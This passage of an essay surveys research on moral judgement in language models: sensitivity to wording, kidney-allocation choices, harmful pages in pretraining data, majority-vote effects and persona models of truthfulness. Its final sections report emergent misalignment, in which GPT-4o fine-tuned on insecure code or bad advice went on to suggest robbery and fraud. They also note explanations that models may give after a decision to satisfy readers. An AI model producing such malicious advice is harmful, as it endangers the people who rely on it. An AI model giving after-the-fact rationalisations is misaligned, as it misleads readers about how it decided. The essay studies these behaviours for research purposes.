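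On average, the changes to the scenarios moved people's ratings by 2.20 points, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and Llama-3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human answers from psychological experiments, did little better at 1.25. The correlation between models' and people's ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the new ones. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, much as Liu and colleagues argued.

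The fall in correlation exaggerates the problem. All the original scenarios were clearly good or bad, with no average human rating between −1.9 and 2.4, so a model could correlate almost perfectly with people just by telling the two groups apart. After the changes, people's average ratings were mostly close to zero, where small differences affect the correlation much more. The sizes of the shifts are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini clearly missed the difference between shaming and shaving. People may also have overlooked some changes, since they gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair into traffic.

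Those results also come from only four models, all fairly old, and a broader study found that models do respond to some changes in a case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 instruction-tuned models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They changed the cases by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly or making the victims members of the reader's family. For each change they calculated:

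shift = P(breaks the rule | changed case) − P(breaks the rule | original case)

Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more than older ones, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less. In a survey of 132 people, the average shifts were similar in size, at 12.2 points for family ties, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for benefits. But benefits had the largest effect on most models, and the models often responded to different scenarios than people did. For the best-matching model from each of six developers, the correlation between its shifts and people's ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. The survey covered only 20 scenarios, so these correlations are imprecise.

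Matching people's responses wouldn't always show that a model reasons better. A phrase like "terrified screams" makes the hostages' suffering more vivid, but it may not be a reason to change the verdict. To test whether a model responds only to relevant changes, researchers first have to decide which changes are relevant, and that is itself a moral judgement.

### Reasons before and after a decision

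If a model gives its answer before its reasons, those reasons cannot have influenced the answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, such as whether it should save one doctor or five criminals. The researchers sometimes asked for the reasons before the decision and sometimes after it.

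Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, half of them consequentialist (concerned with outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and half deontological (concerned with duties and rights, such as treating everyone equally). The researchers gave earlier reasons more weight: 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. If C, D and O are the total weights of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons, the score for an answer is:

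(C − D) / (C + D + O)

The score runs from −1 for purely deontological reasons to +1 for purely consequentialist ones. For example, if an answer mentions the number of lives, then equality, then life expectancy, C is 1 + 1/3 and D is 1/2, so the score is about 0.45.

| Order | Average score for reasons | Larger group saved, when sizes differed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | 0.05 | 79% |
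| Decision, then reasons | 0.23 | 64% |

When models decided first, their reasons referred more to outcomes than when they reasoned first, but they saved the larger group less often. Across models, reasons given before a decision better predicted how often the model saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards did. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given after a decision may serve to satisfy the reader, while reasoning before it reveals more about how the model decided.

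Writing reasons first changed the choices, but writing any text of that length might have done the same. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) controlled for this by comparing moral reasoning with a non-moral task of the same length. In versions of Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, reasoning about what was at stake moved the model's choice further towards its own moral judgement than the non-moral task did. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect, so moral vocabulary alone may explain some of it, but not all.

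Samway and colleagues also found that post-training can change a model's reasons without changing its choices much. The kind of argument a model offers is therefore partly a matter of style. They compared 12 versions of one Tülu model, each trained on a different set of preferred and rejected answers. Relative to the original model, the average score for reasons changed by −0.05 to +0.24, and the share of cases in which the model saved the larger group changed by −2 to +9 percentage points.

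### Choosing who gets a kidney

Part of moral reasoning is recognising when the considerations are closely balanced. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the one available kidney, and compared their answers with those from earlier studies of people. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants.

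The models usually agreed with people when every consideration favoured the same patient. When considerations conflicted, some models based their choice on a single feature. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Like the DeepSeek models, people generally put age first, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had other serious health problems. A model that follows a strict order of priorities isn't weighing the considerations against each other, although such an order is a possible moral principle.

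The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option, whereas people did so across most cases. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. When the option wasn't available, people chose against the majority in 17.3 per cent of answers, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the models.

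That last comparison is less informative about reasoning because the human figure comes from many people who disagreed with one another, while each model answered the same questions repeatedly. One careful person would probably give similar answers each time too. The coin-flip results are more relevant, though indecision isn't always a sign of careful thought. In a university news article also called *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggested that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept responsibility for the outcome.

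Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. This made the models express indecision more often, but for more than 60 per cent of their undecided answers, the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person was undecided. They had learned to express indecision without learning when people are undecided, which is close to what critics mean by rhetoric.

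### Human inconsistency and the effects of post-training

People's moral judgements also depend on wording. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes research in which people leaned towards inaction when a dilemma used the word "kill" and towards action when it emphasised "save". *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that order effects are also widespread in moral decisions. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but disapprove of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. Their verdict on a case like this can depend on which one they see first. Sensitivity to wording therefore can't rule out moral reasoning in language models unless it also rules it out in people.

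Still, models can be less consistent than people. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung and colleagues, 2025), most models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was phrased. A model with this bias might contradict itself by answering "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people's answers stayed relatively stable under such changes.

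Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that these biases probably come from turning models into chatbots. Most of the models in these studies had been post-trained, which limits what the results show about pretraining. A base model might lack the tendency to answer "no", to prefer high principles or to avoid flipping a coin. However, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) traces models' cognitive biases in general mainly to pretraining, with later training modifying them.

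### Better tests of competence

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that some pessimistic results come from poor tests. They re-examined MoReBench, which scores models' answers against philosophers' criteria, and asked models to write the criteria themselves. Lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 per cent. Four small models' lists covered 81 to 86 per cent, while their answers had scored 54 to 58 per cent. Many of the philosophers' criteria also broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

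This is good evidence that models know more relevant considerations than they mention in a single answer. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model can list considerations without weighing them, and a longer list is more likely to include the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar take the good results from small models as a sign of moral knowledge, while Kasat and colleagues take similar results from small and large models as a sign of learned style. We would expect similar scores across sizes under either explanation, so they can't show which is right.

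Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose tests that don't require a correct answer to a dilemma. A competent model should give the same verdict when only the wording changes, and its verdicts should not swing back and forth as the stakes rise. It should also avoid near-random choices and accept an option that everyone involved prefers and the relevant authorities permit. They measure decisiveness as:

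D = 1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p))

Here p is how often the model takes a particular action at each level of stakes. A model that always makes the same choice scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A model that never flipped a coin over the kidney would score well on this measure, but Dickerson and colleagues count never flipping a coin as a fault. Libert and colleagues do allow a model to decline to act if it does so consistently.

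One study tested nine models as agents in three situations, including a chemical leak and a sales call with a confused elderly customer. Each situation had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes. At one level of stakes, changing only the wording shifted the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a shift of more than 50 points in at least one case.

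The models responded to the stakes in a more orderly way. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation, how often the model acted stayed roughly constant or moved mostly in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet recommended an upgrade to the elderly customer 96 per cent of the time when it cost little, but only 2 per cent when it would take half her pension. This suggests that its choices depended on the harm to the customer, though the wording also had a large effect in some situations.

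A model could also be consistent because it fails to consider the details. In a third situation, Claude Sonnet always gave a bank customer the details of the bank's data policy. It often still did so after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Libert and colleagues leave open whether models have a stable moral policy that wording partly obscures, or whether next-token prediction makes their verdicts depend entirely on wording. Running the same paraphrases on base models and their post-trained versions would help show how much of that dependence comes from pretraining.

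## Why does sound moral judgement survive so much bad reasoning in the data?

Lazar's puzzle is that language models seem to judge moral cases better than a typical writer does, even though they learn by predicting what people write, including their excuses and prejudices. Part of the explanation may be that the text discusses wrongdoing more often than it promotes it. Prediction may also favour right answers over wrong ones, because mistakes that differ from writer to writer can cancel out and may be harder to predict than answers that follow a rule. Researchers have tested both ideas about mistakes, but in chess, invented facts and mathematics rather than in ethics.

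### How much bad moral reasoning the text contains

Atari and colleagues found that moral content is rare in everyday talk, but a model's moral judgement depends more on how much of that content is bad. The closest measurements of this are counts of web pages that promote harm and pages that discuss it.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages for five kinds of harm. A million came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a million each from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections that developers use for pretraining. The labels separate pages that promote harm, such as one that encourages racial hatred, from pages that discuss it, such as an encyclopaedia's history of riots.

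| Collection | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence | Promotes any of the five harms | Discusses any of the five harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

In FineWeb, pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by almost 12 to 1. These labels came from GPT-4o, which missed 39 per cent of the pages promoting hate or violence in an expert-labelled test set. But even if FineWeb contained twice as many pages promoting hate or violence as GPT-4o found, discussion would still outnumber promotion by more than five to one. Self-inflicted harm is an exception, with slightly more FineWeb pages promoting it (1.6 per cent) than discussing it (1.3 per cent). Most of the harmful pages in that category concern extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts.

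Mendu and colleagues' category includes neutral reports that discuss a wrong without condemning it, as well as criticism. Neutral reports can still be informative. If a newspaper reports that police arrested a man for beating his neighbour, a model learns what tends to follow such an act, even if the reporter never calls it wrong.

A different method gives a similar figure for harmful text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, an open training collection that its developers had already filtered, using a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The classifier scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents scoring 3 or more made up 5.5 per cent of the tokens.

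Filtering raises the share of pages that discuss harm more than it reduces the share that promote it. FineWeb has almost as large a share of pages promoting harm as Common Crawl, but three times the share discussing it. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to quality filters, which remove many shopping sites, leaving a higher proportion of news, health and law pages.

Filters aimed at harmful text tend to be crude. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three usual kinds:

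- Lists of banned web addresses remove pornography but miss most other offensive text.
- Lists of banned words also remove pages that discuss a slur without using it as an insult.
- Classifiers can take context into account, but many have been private products. One of these, Google SafeSearch, mostly detects pornography.

The filtering described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still mainly targets sexual content and personal data, and detectors for individual harms are only planned. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it, whereas filtering for quality made them more likely to write it and better at recognising it.

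None of these figures directly measures bad moral reasoning. A page that sells stolen passwords promotes harm without containing any moral argument, while a polite newspaper column arguing that poor people deserve their poverty would pass most filters. Filtering can therefore explain why models are trained on less abuse, but not why they would resist bad arguments written in respectable language.

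Hypocrisy may also help sound moral judgement survive. Someone who breaks a promise is unlikely to publish an essay arguing that promises don't matter, and might well complain if someone else broke a promise to them. A model learns from what people write, not what they do, so it may learn from text that states good norms more often than its writers follow them. This is plausible, but we cannot confirm it by counting pages.

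### A majority vote among writers

A model can sometimes do better than every person whose output it learned from, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, explain as a kind of majority vote. Suppose there are k writers, and writer i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). If they all write equally often about every question, the model with the lowest loss learns their average:

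f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x), summed over i = 1, …, k

If the model picks answers at random with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the writers' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. It can do better if it favours the more probable answers, which is what lowering the temperature T does. The usual formula raises each probability p(y) to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

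p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T), summed over all answers y′

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Suppose each writer answers correctly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. At T = 0.25, the power is 4, so the probability of the right answer becomes 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296 / 0.1552, or about 84 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' proofs use a slightly different formula, which gives about 69 per cent here. As T approaches zero, the model always gives the most probable answer under either formula.

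The right answer doesn't even need a majority. If 40 per cent of answers are right and the rest are split equally among six different errors, each error has only 10 per cent. The right answer is then the most common one, and low temperature helps it even more:

| What the writers' answers look like | Model right at T = 1 | Model right at T = 0.25 | Model right as T approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
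| 60% right, 40% one error | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 40% right, six errors with 10% each | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% one error | 40% | 16% | 0% |

The last row shows why this helps less with yes-or-no verdicts. Such a question has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken writers give it, and a right answer with 40 per cent support loses. Open questions, such as what someone should do about a friend's drinking, can be answered wrongly in more ways.

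Many moral tests of base models take the more probable of "True" and "False" as the answer, which is the same as setting the temperature to zero. Their scores therefore already include the effect of a majority vote, which helps when the majority is right and hurts when it is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 50 million parameters to predict moves in human chess games, using only games by players below a rating limit for each model. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, probably ones where a weak player might blunder badly. Different players blunder in different ways, so the good move can still be the most common one.

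A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suggest that this explains the result. In their view, a player rated 1,000 is like a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 2,000 also knows things that one rated 1,500 doesn't, and averaging the weaker players' moves can't supply that knowledge.

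*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the minority effect with invented facts. Each simulated expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20 per cent at temperature 1.

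### When writers share their mistakes

Abreu and colleagues point out that majority voting fails if people make the same mistake. They suggest that a model can still do well if people write more about what they know.

For example, suppose a nurse is right about 90 per cent of questions on medical consent and 50 per cent of questions on contracts, while a solicitor is the reverse. Each is right 70 per cent of the time overall. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model trained on their work is also right 70 per cent of the time at T = 1. But if each writes three-quarters of the text on their own subject, the model is right 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 80 per cent of the time, without lowering the temperature. (These figures are illustrative.)

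In the simulations, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas.

The people who write most about a moral subject may not be the most reliable on it. Nurses who care for the dying probably know more than most people about the ethics of that care, and they may write more about it. But fanatics also write a lot about the subjects on which they are most mistaken.

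Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine two facts that no single expert knew together. It answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for simple shortcuts, and more than 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A model might similarly judge an unfamiliar case about a patient with dementia by combining one writer's account of why consent matters with another's account of how dementia affects consent. Its moral reasoning would then go beyond any one writer's, but the experiment supports this idea only modestly.

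Some evidence suggests that people's moral judgements contain the kind of random variation that averaging can remove. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* asked people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, then to rate them again about a week later. On average, 14 per cent of people crossed the scale's midpoint between the two ratings, so if these dilemmas have right answers, those people were wrong at least once.

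However, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, which means that much of the difference between people was stable. Stable errors can also cancel out across a population if one person is too harsh where another is too lenient, but not if most people are too harsh about the same thing.

### Random errors and false rules in mathematics

The other explanation is that a model may prefer consistent answers even when inconsistent ones are just as common. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

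Suppose the problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as a slip that gives 2x + 11. In another, the errors were coherent and followed a false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

A simple comparison between the correct answer and one wrong answer would be misleading here. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among ten possible errors. The correct answer beats each error by ten to one, even though the model has no overall preference for being right. This is the minority effect again. To find out whether there was anything more, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the errors that the error generator could have produced, about 12 per problem on average:

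share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(errorᵢ)]

A model that only matches the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 per cent.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share against random errors | Correct answer's share against a false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the correct answer when the alternatives were random errors. Comparing the correct answer only with the error that had appeared in training would have given 77.6 per cent, which greatly exaggerates the model's preference for correct answers. A separate set of problems, each of which appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, gave 59.4 per cent at the same model size.

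The smaller models spread much of their probability over wrong answers that had never appeared in training, so their low scores don't show a preference for mistakes. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on similar problems with no false solutions, the correct answer's share was still only 64.1 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for a model with 86 million parameters.

Models of every size showed no preference for the correct answer over the answers produced by the false rules. Scores fell slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false rules produced shorter answers, which tend to get higher probability. When Krestnikov compared answers of equal length, the scores rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

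Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, gave similar results on problems they had not seen. The correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against a false rule. The preference for correct answers over random errors was therefore modest, and it didn't grow with model size over this range.

One false rule was an exception. It changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, and the model still favoured the correct answer 55.6 per cent of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

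The frequency of the errors also mattered. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed a false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs. When 80 per cent did, it preferred the false answer in 90 per cent of pairs. Random errors did less damage. When each correct solution appeared alongside four solutions with different random errors, a model that matched the frequencies in the data would have given the correct answer a share of 20 per cent, but the model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1 per cent.

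### Why Krestnikov withdrew the compression explanation

The paper's title reflects an earlier theory. According to the principle of minimum description length, the best account M of some data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the account itself and L(D | M) is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. One false rule takes little space, but 5,000 random errors have to be listed one by one. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour the correct rule over random errors and have no reason to favour it over an equally short false rule.

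This fits the main results, but the theory also predicts that the correct answer will do better against longer and more complicated false rules. Krestnikov tried two ways of testing this.

In one experiment, the wrong answer to each problem came from one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one rule to two increased the proportion of pairs in which the smallest model preferred the correct answer from 47.0 to 79.1 per cent. But the correct answer's share of the total probability hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The model had only divided the wrong answers' share between two answers instead of giving it all to one. An earlier version of the paper presented the increase in preference as its main evidence for compression.

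The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication. The rule added a number to a × b, chosen from a list of L numbers by the remainder when a was divided by L, so a longer list made a longer rule. As L increased from 1 to 64, the correct answer's share against the one error that had appeared in training rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent in the largest of the four main models. Its share against all the errors the rule could have produced fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. The apparent benefit arose because the model had not learned the list and so spread its probability over the possible errors.

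Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the experiments had shown compression to be the mechanism, and kept compression only as their motivation. In a further experiment, a single visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The correct answer's share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 per cent in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, below the 50 per cent expected from matching frequencies. This suggests that the share depends on whether the model can predict the error.

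In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1 per cent of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. The models may have become less certain about the correct answers without coming to prefer the false ones. Even so, errors that look scattered can lose their disadvantage if some visible feature predicts them.

### Excuses and prejudices

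Krestnikov tried the same approach on Wikipedia paragraphs and found no preference for the truth when a false replacement was consistent, such as "Japan" for every "France". None of these experiments used moral verdicts, so applying their results to morality is an inference.

Suppose a thousand stories describe someone who gave away a friend's secret. Most of the friends complain that they had asked for it to stay private. The excuses vary more. One person had been drinking, and another assumed everybody already knew. If excuses behave like random errors, a model trained on these stories won't assign much probability to any single excuse, and the norm of keeping secrets will stand out.

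However, self-serving excuses are not entirely random. Many can be predicted by the simple rule that the speaker was not to blame, which makes them more like the errors that depended on a visible digit. A model should learn that culprits excuse themselves, but this will do little harm to its own verdicts only if it can tell when a culprit is speaking.

The preference for correct answers over random errors also may not apply to yes-or-no moral judgements. In Krestnikov's main test with random errors, every problem had at least four possible wrong answers, but "Was this wrong?" has only one. The preference may still apply to moral explanations and advice, which can be wrong in many ways.

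A model may not need either effect on clear-cut cases. Given the 95 per cent agreement among voters on the forum posts in ETHICS, a model that matched their opinions would already be right about that often by the benchmark's standard. We would expect high scores on such cases if most people judge them correctly and say so.

Where people disagree more, a preference for predictable answers won't always favour good ones. Ordinary morality has many exceptions, such as lying to keep a party a surprise. "Always obey your husband" is a bad rule, but it is easier to apply consistently than a sensible view of when to compromise in a marriage.

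Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a model to avoid a prejudice shared by a whole society, which is a coherent error. The writers' mistakes all point the same way, so they don't cancel out, and the model can predict them from features such as a character's sex or race.

Conflict with other beliefs might weaken a prejudice. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the false rules' answers against other calculations, the smallest model preferred the correct answer in 70.9 per cent of pairs, up from 47.2 per cent without them. A defence of slavery might similarly conflict with what the same writers say about cruelty and freedom. But Krestnikov measured this only with the pairwise comparison that had exaggerated other effects, and people are good at inventing reasons why their principles don't apply to a despised group.

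If a prejudice does survive, a low temperature makes the model express it more often. The earlier calculation, in which 60 per cent right became 84 per cent right, applies equally to errors. If 60 per cent of the verdicts in the relevant text express the same prejudice, a model that has learned those frequencies will express it 84 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.25.

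## How does a model keep good and bad voices apart?

Averaging does not remove a prejudice that most writers share. But the averaging argument treats writers as indistinguishable, and real text is full of clues about who is writing. A model that uses those clues can predict a bigot's next sentence from what other bigots write and a nurse's from what other nurses write, without blending the two. It still learns the bigot's reasoning, but as the reasoning of a certain kind of writer.

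If z is the kind of writer, x the text so far and y the continuation, the model's prediction is:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over z

Take an online discussion of a man who secretly reads his wife's messages. Half the writers respect her privacy, and 90 per cent of them call it wrong. The other half think wives owe their husbands obedience, and only 20 per cent of them call it wrong. With no clue about the writer, the best prediction for "wrong" is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 55 per cent. But if a comment opens with a phrase that the second group uses nine times as often, the chance that its writer respects her privacy falls to 10 per cent, and the prediction for "wrong" falls to 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 27 per cent. An opening that favours the first group just as strongly raises it to 83 per cent. (The figures are illustrative.)

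Andreas's network did something similar when it identified the types of author in his imaginary encyclopedia. To separate good moral reasoning from bad, a model would also have to recognise what good reasoners have in common across different subjects.

### Truthful writers as a group

Researchers first developed this idea for facts. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how models can separate true statements from false ones when nobody labels the training text. They suggested that truthful writers' texts have features in common. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts. A model that groups such writers together has learned a truthful persona, which it can apply to topics that only some of them have covered.

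If this is right, a model should adopt a persona before it answers. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Using only the model's activations on the question, a probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of a classifier's accuracy) of about 65 per cent. The probe did best with activations from the end of the question, and no better than chance with those from the instruction before it.

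That result is modest, and you don't need a persona to explain it. Some questions contain a false assumption, so a probe that detected trick questions might do just as well.

In a more persuasive experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The facts did not carry over, because knowing that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help with a question about weather and climate.

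| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (automatic grader) | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (human graders) | Truthful answers, second misconceptions test (human graders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Training on a quarter of the truthful examples worked about as well as training on the full set, as we would expect if training brought out an existing persona. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have partly learned to say no. On the second test, the improvement from truthful training was within the margin of error, although the drop from untruthful training was not.

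### An arithmetic test

Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on invented arithmetic to test whether the training text must contain groups of similar writers. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, so applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5, but some writers used it for subtraction and wrote 1. A label at the start of each equation identified the writer.

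Three writers used all four symbols, and four others used only the first three symbols. In one version of the text, two of these three writers were nearly always truthful and the third was nearly always wrong. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap between them. The researchers then tested what the network predicted when the other four writers used the fourth symbol.

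In the first version, the network predicted true answers for a writer who had been truthful so far and false answers for one who had been wrong. In the second, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers for the most truthful of the four writers, because that writer most resembled one who was wrong about the fourth symbol. Both versions of the text contained true answers for every symbol, but only the first gave the network a way to connect them.

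Just before the network answered, probes could recover the true answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 per cent, whichever kind of writer the equation came from. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation recovered that answer in at most 48 per cent of cases. Joshi and colleagues infer that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the writer.

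Real writers aren't labelled and don't divide so neatly into two groups, and none of these experiments involved moral verdicts. The idea carries over to morality only if people who reason well about one moral question also reason well about others and write in recognisably similar ways. This seems plausible for the difference between a thoughtful advice columnist and a forum user who enjoys humiliating people, but less so for respectable prejudice. A polite column defending such a prejudice has the style of a good essay, so a model that grouped writers by style would put it with the good voices. Moral judgement is also uneven within a person, as with the many people who wrote wisely about friendship but defended slavery.

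### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to AI assistants. Their persona selection model makes three main claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. Post-training adjusts the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that replies to the user. Each training example serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like.
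3. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

The second claim resembles Bayes' rule. If developers train a model to give reply y to request x, then for each persona z:

new p(z) ∝ p(y | x, z) · old p(z)

Training a model on a reply makes personas that would have given that reply more probable, along with all their other traits. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the nineteenth century. Another model, trained only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

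Assistants also make odd remarks that nobody would train them to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These remarks suggest that assistants draw on human characters, but they reveal little about moral traits. Experiments in which researchers train a model to do something harmful are more informative.

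### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model, and did not appear when the code was secure or when the flawed code had an educational purpose. Marks and colleagues also report that broad misalignment disappears if the user's prompt asks for insecure code.

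The persona selection model explains both results. Imagine three possible characters for the Assistant, with different chances of slipping a flaw into code when nobody has asked for one:

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw | Probability after one flawed answer | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 10% | 30% | 11% |
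| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 50% | 89% |

Two examples are enough to make malice the most likely explanation. If the user had asked for a flaw, to teach a security class, for example, all three characters would have supplied one, so the probabilities would hardly have changed.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the careless character added flaws as often as the malicious one, it would have 75 per cent of the probability, and the model should become incompetent instead of evil. Careless programmers probably write most insecure code. The persona selection model could therefore also have explained the opposite finding, so emergent misalignment is a weaker test of it than it first appears. The effect of asking for flawed code is better evidence, because the code stays much the same and only its implications about the writer change.

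Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested how widely it occurs. They gave models 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. They also trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

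The training probably did more than remove the habit of refusing harmful requests, which developers add in post-training, because the effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

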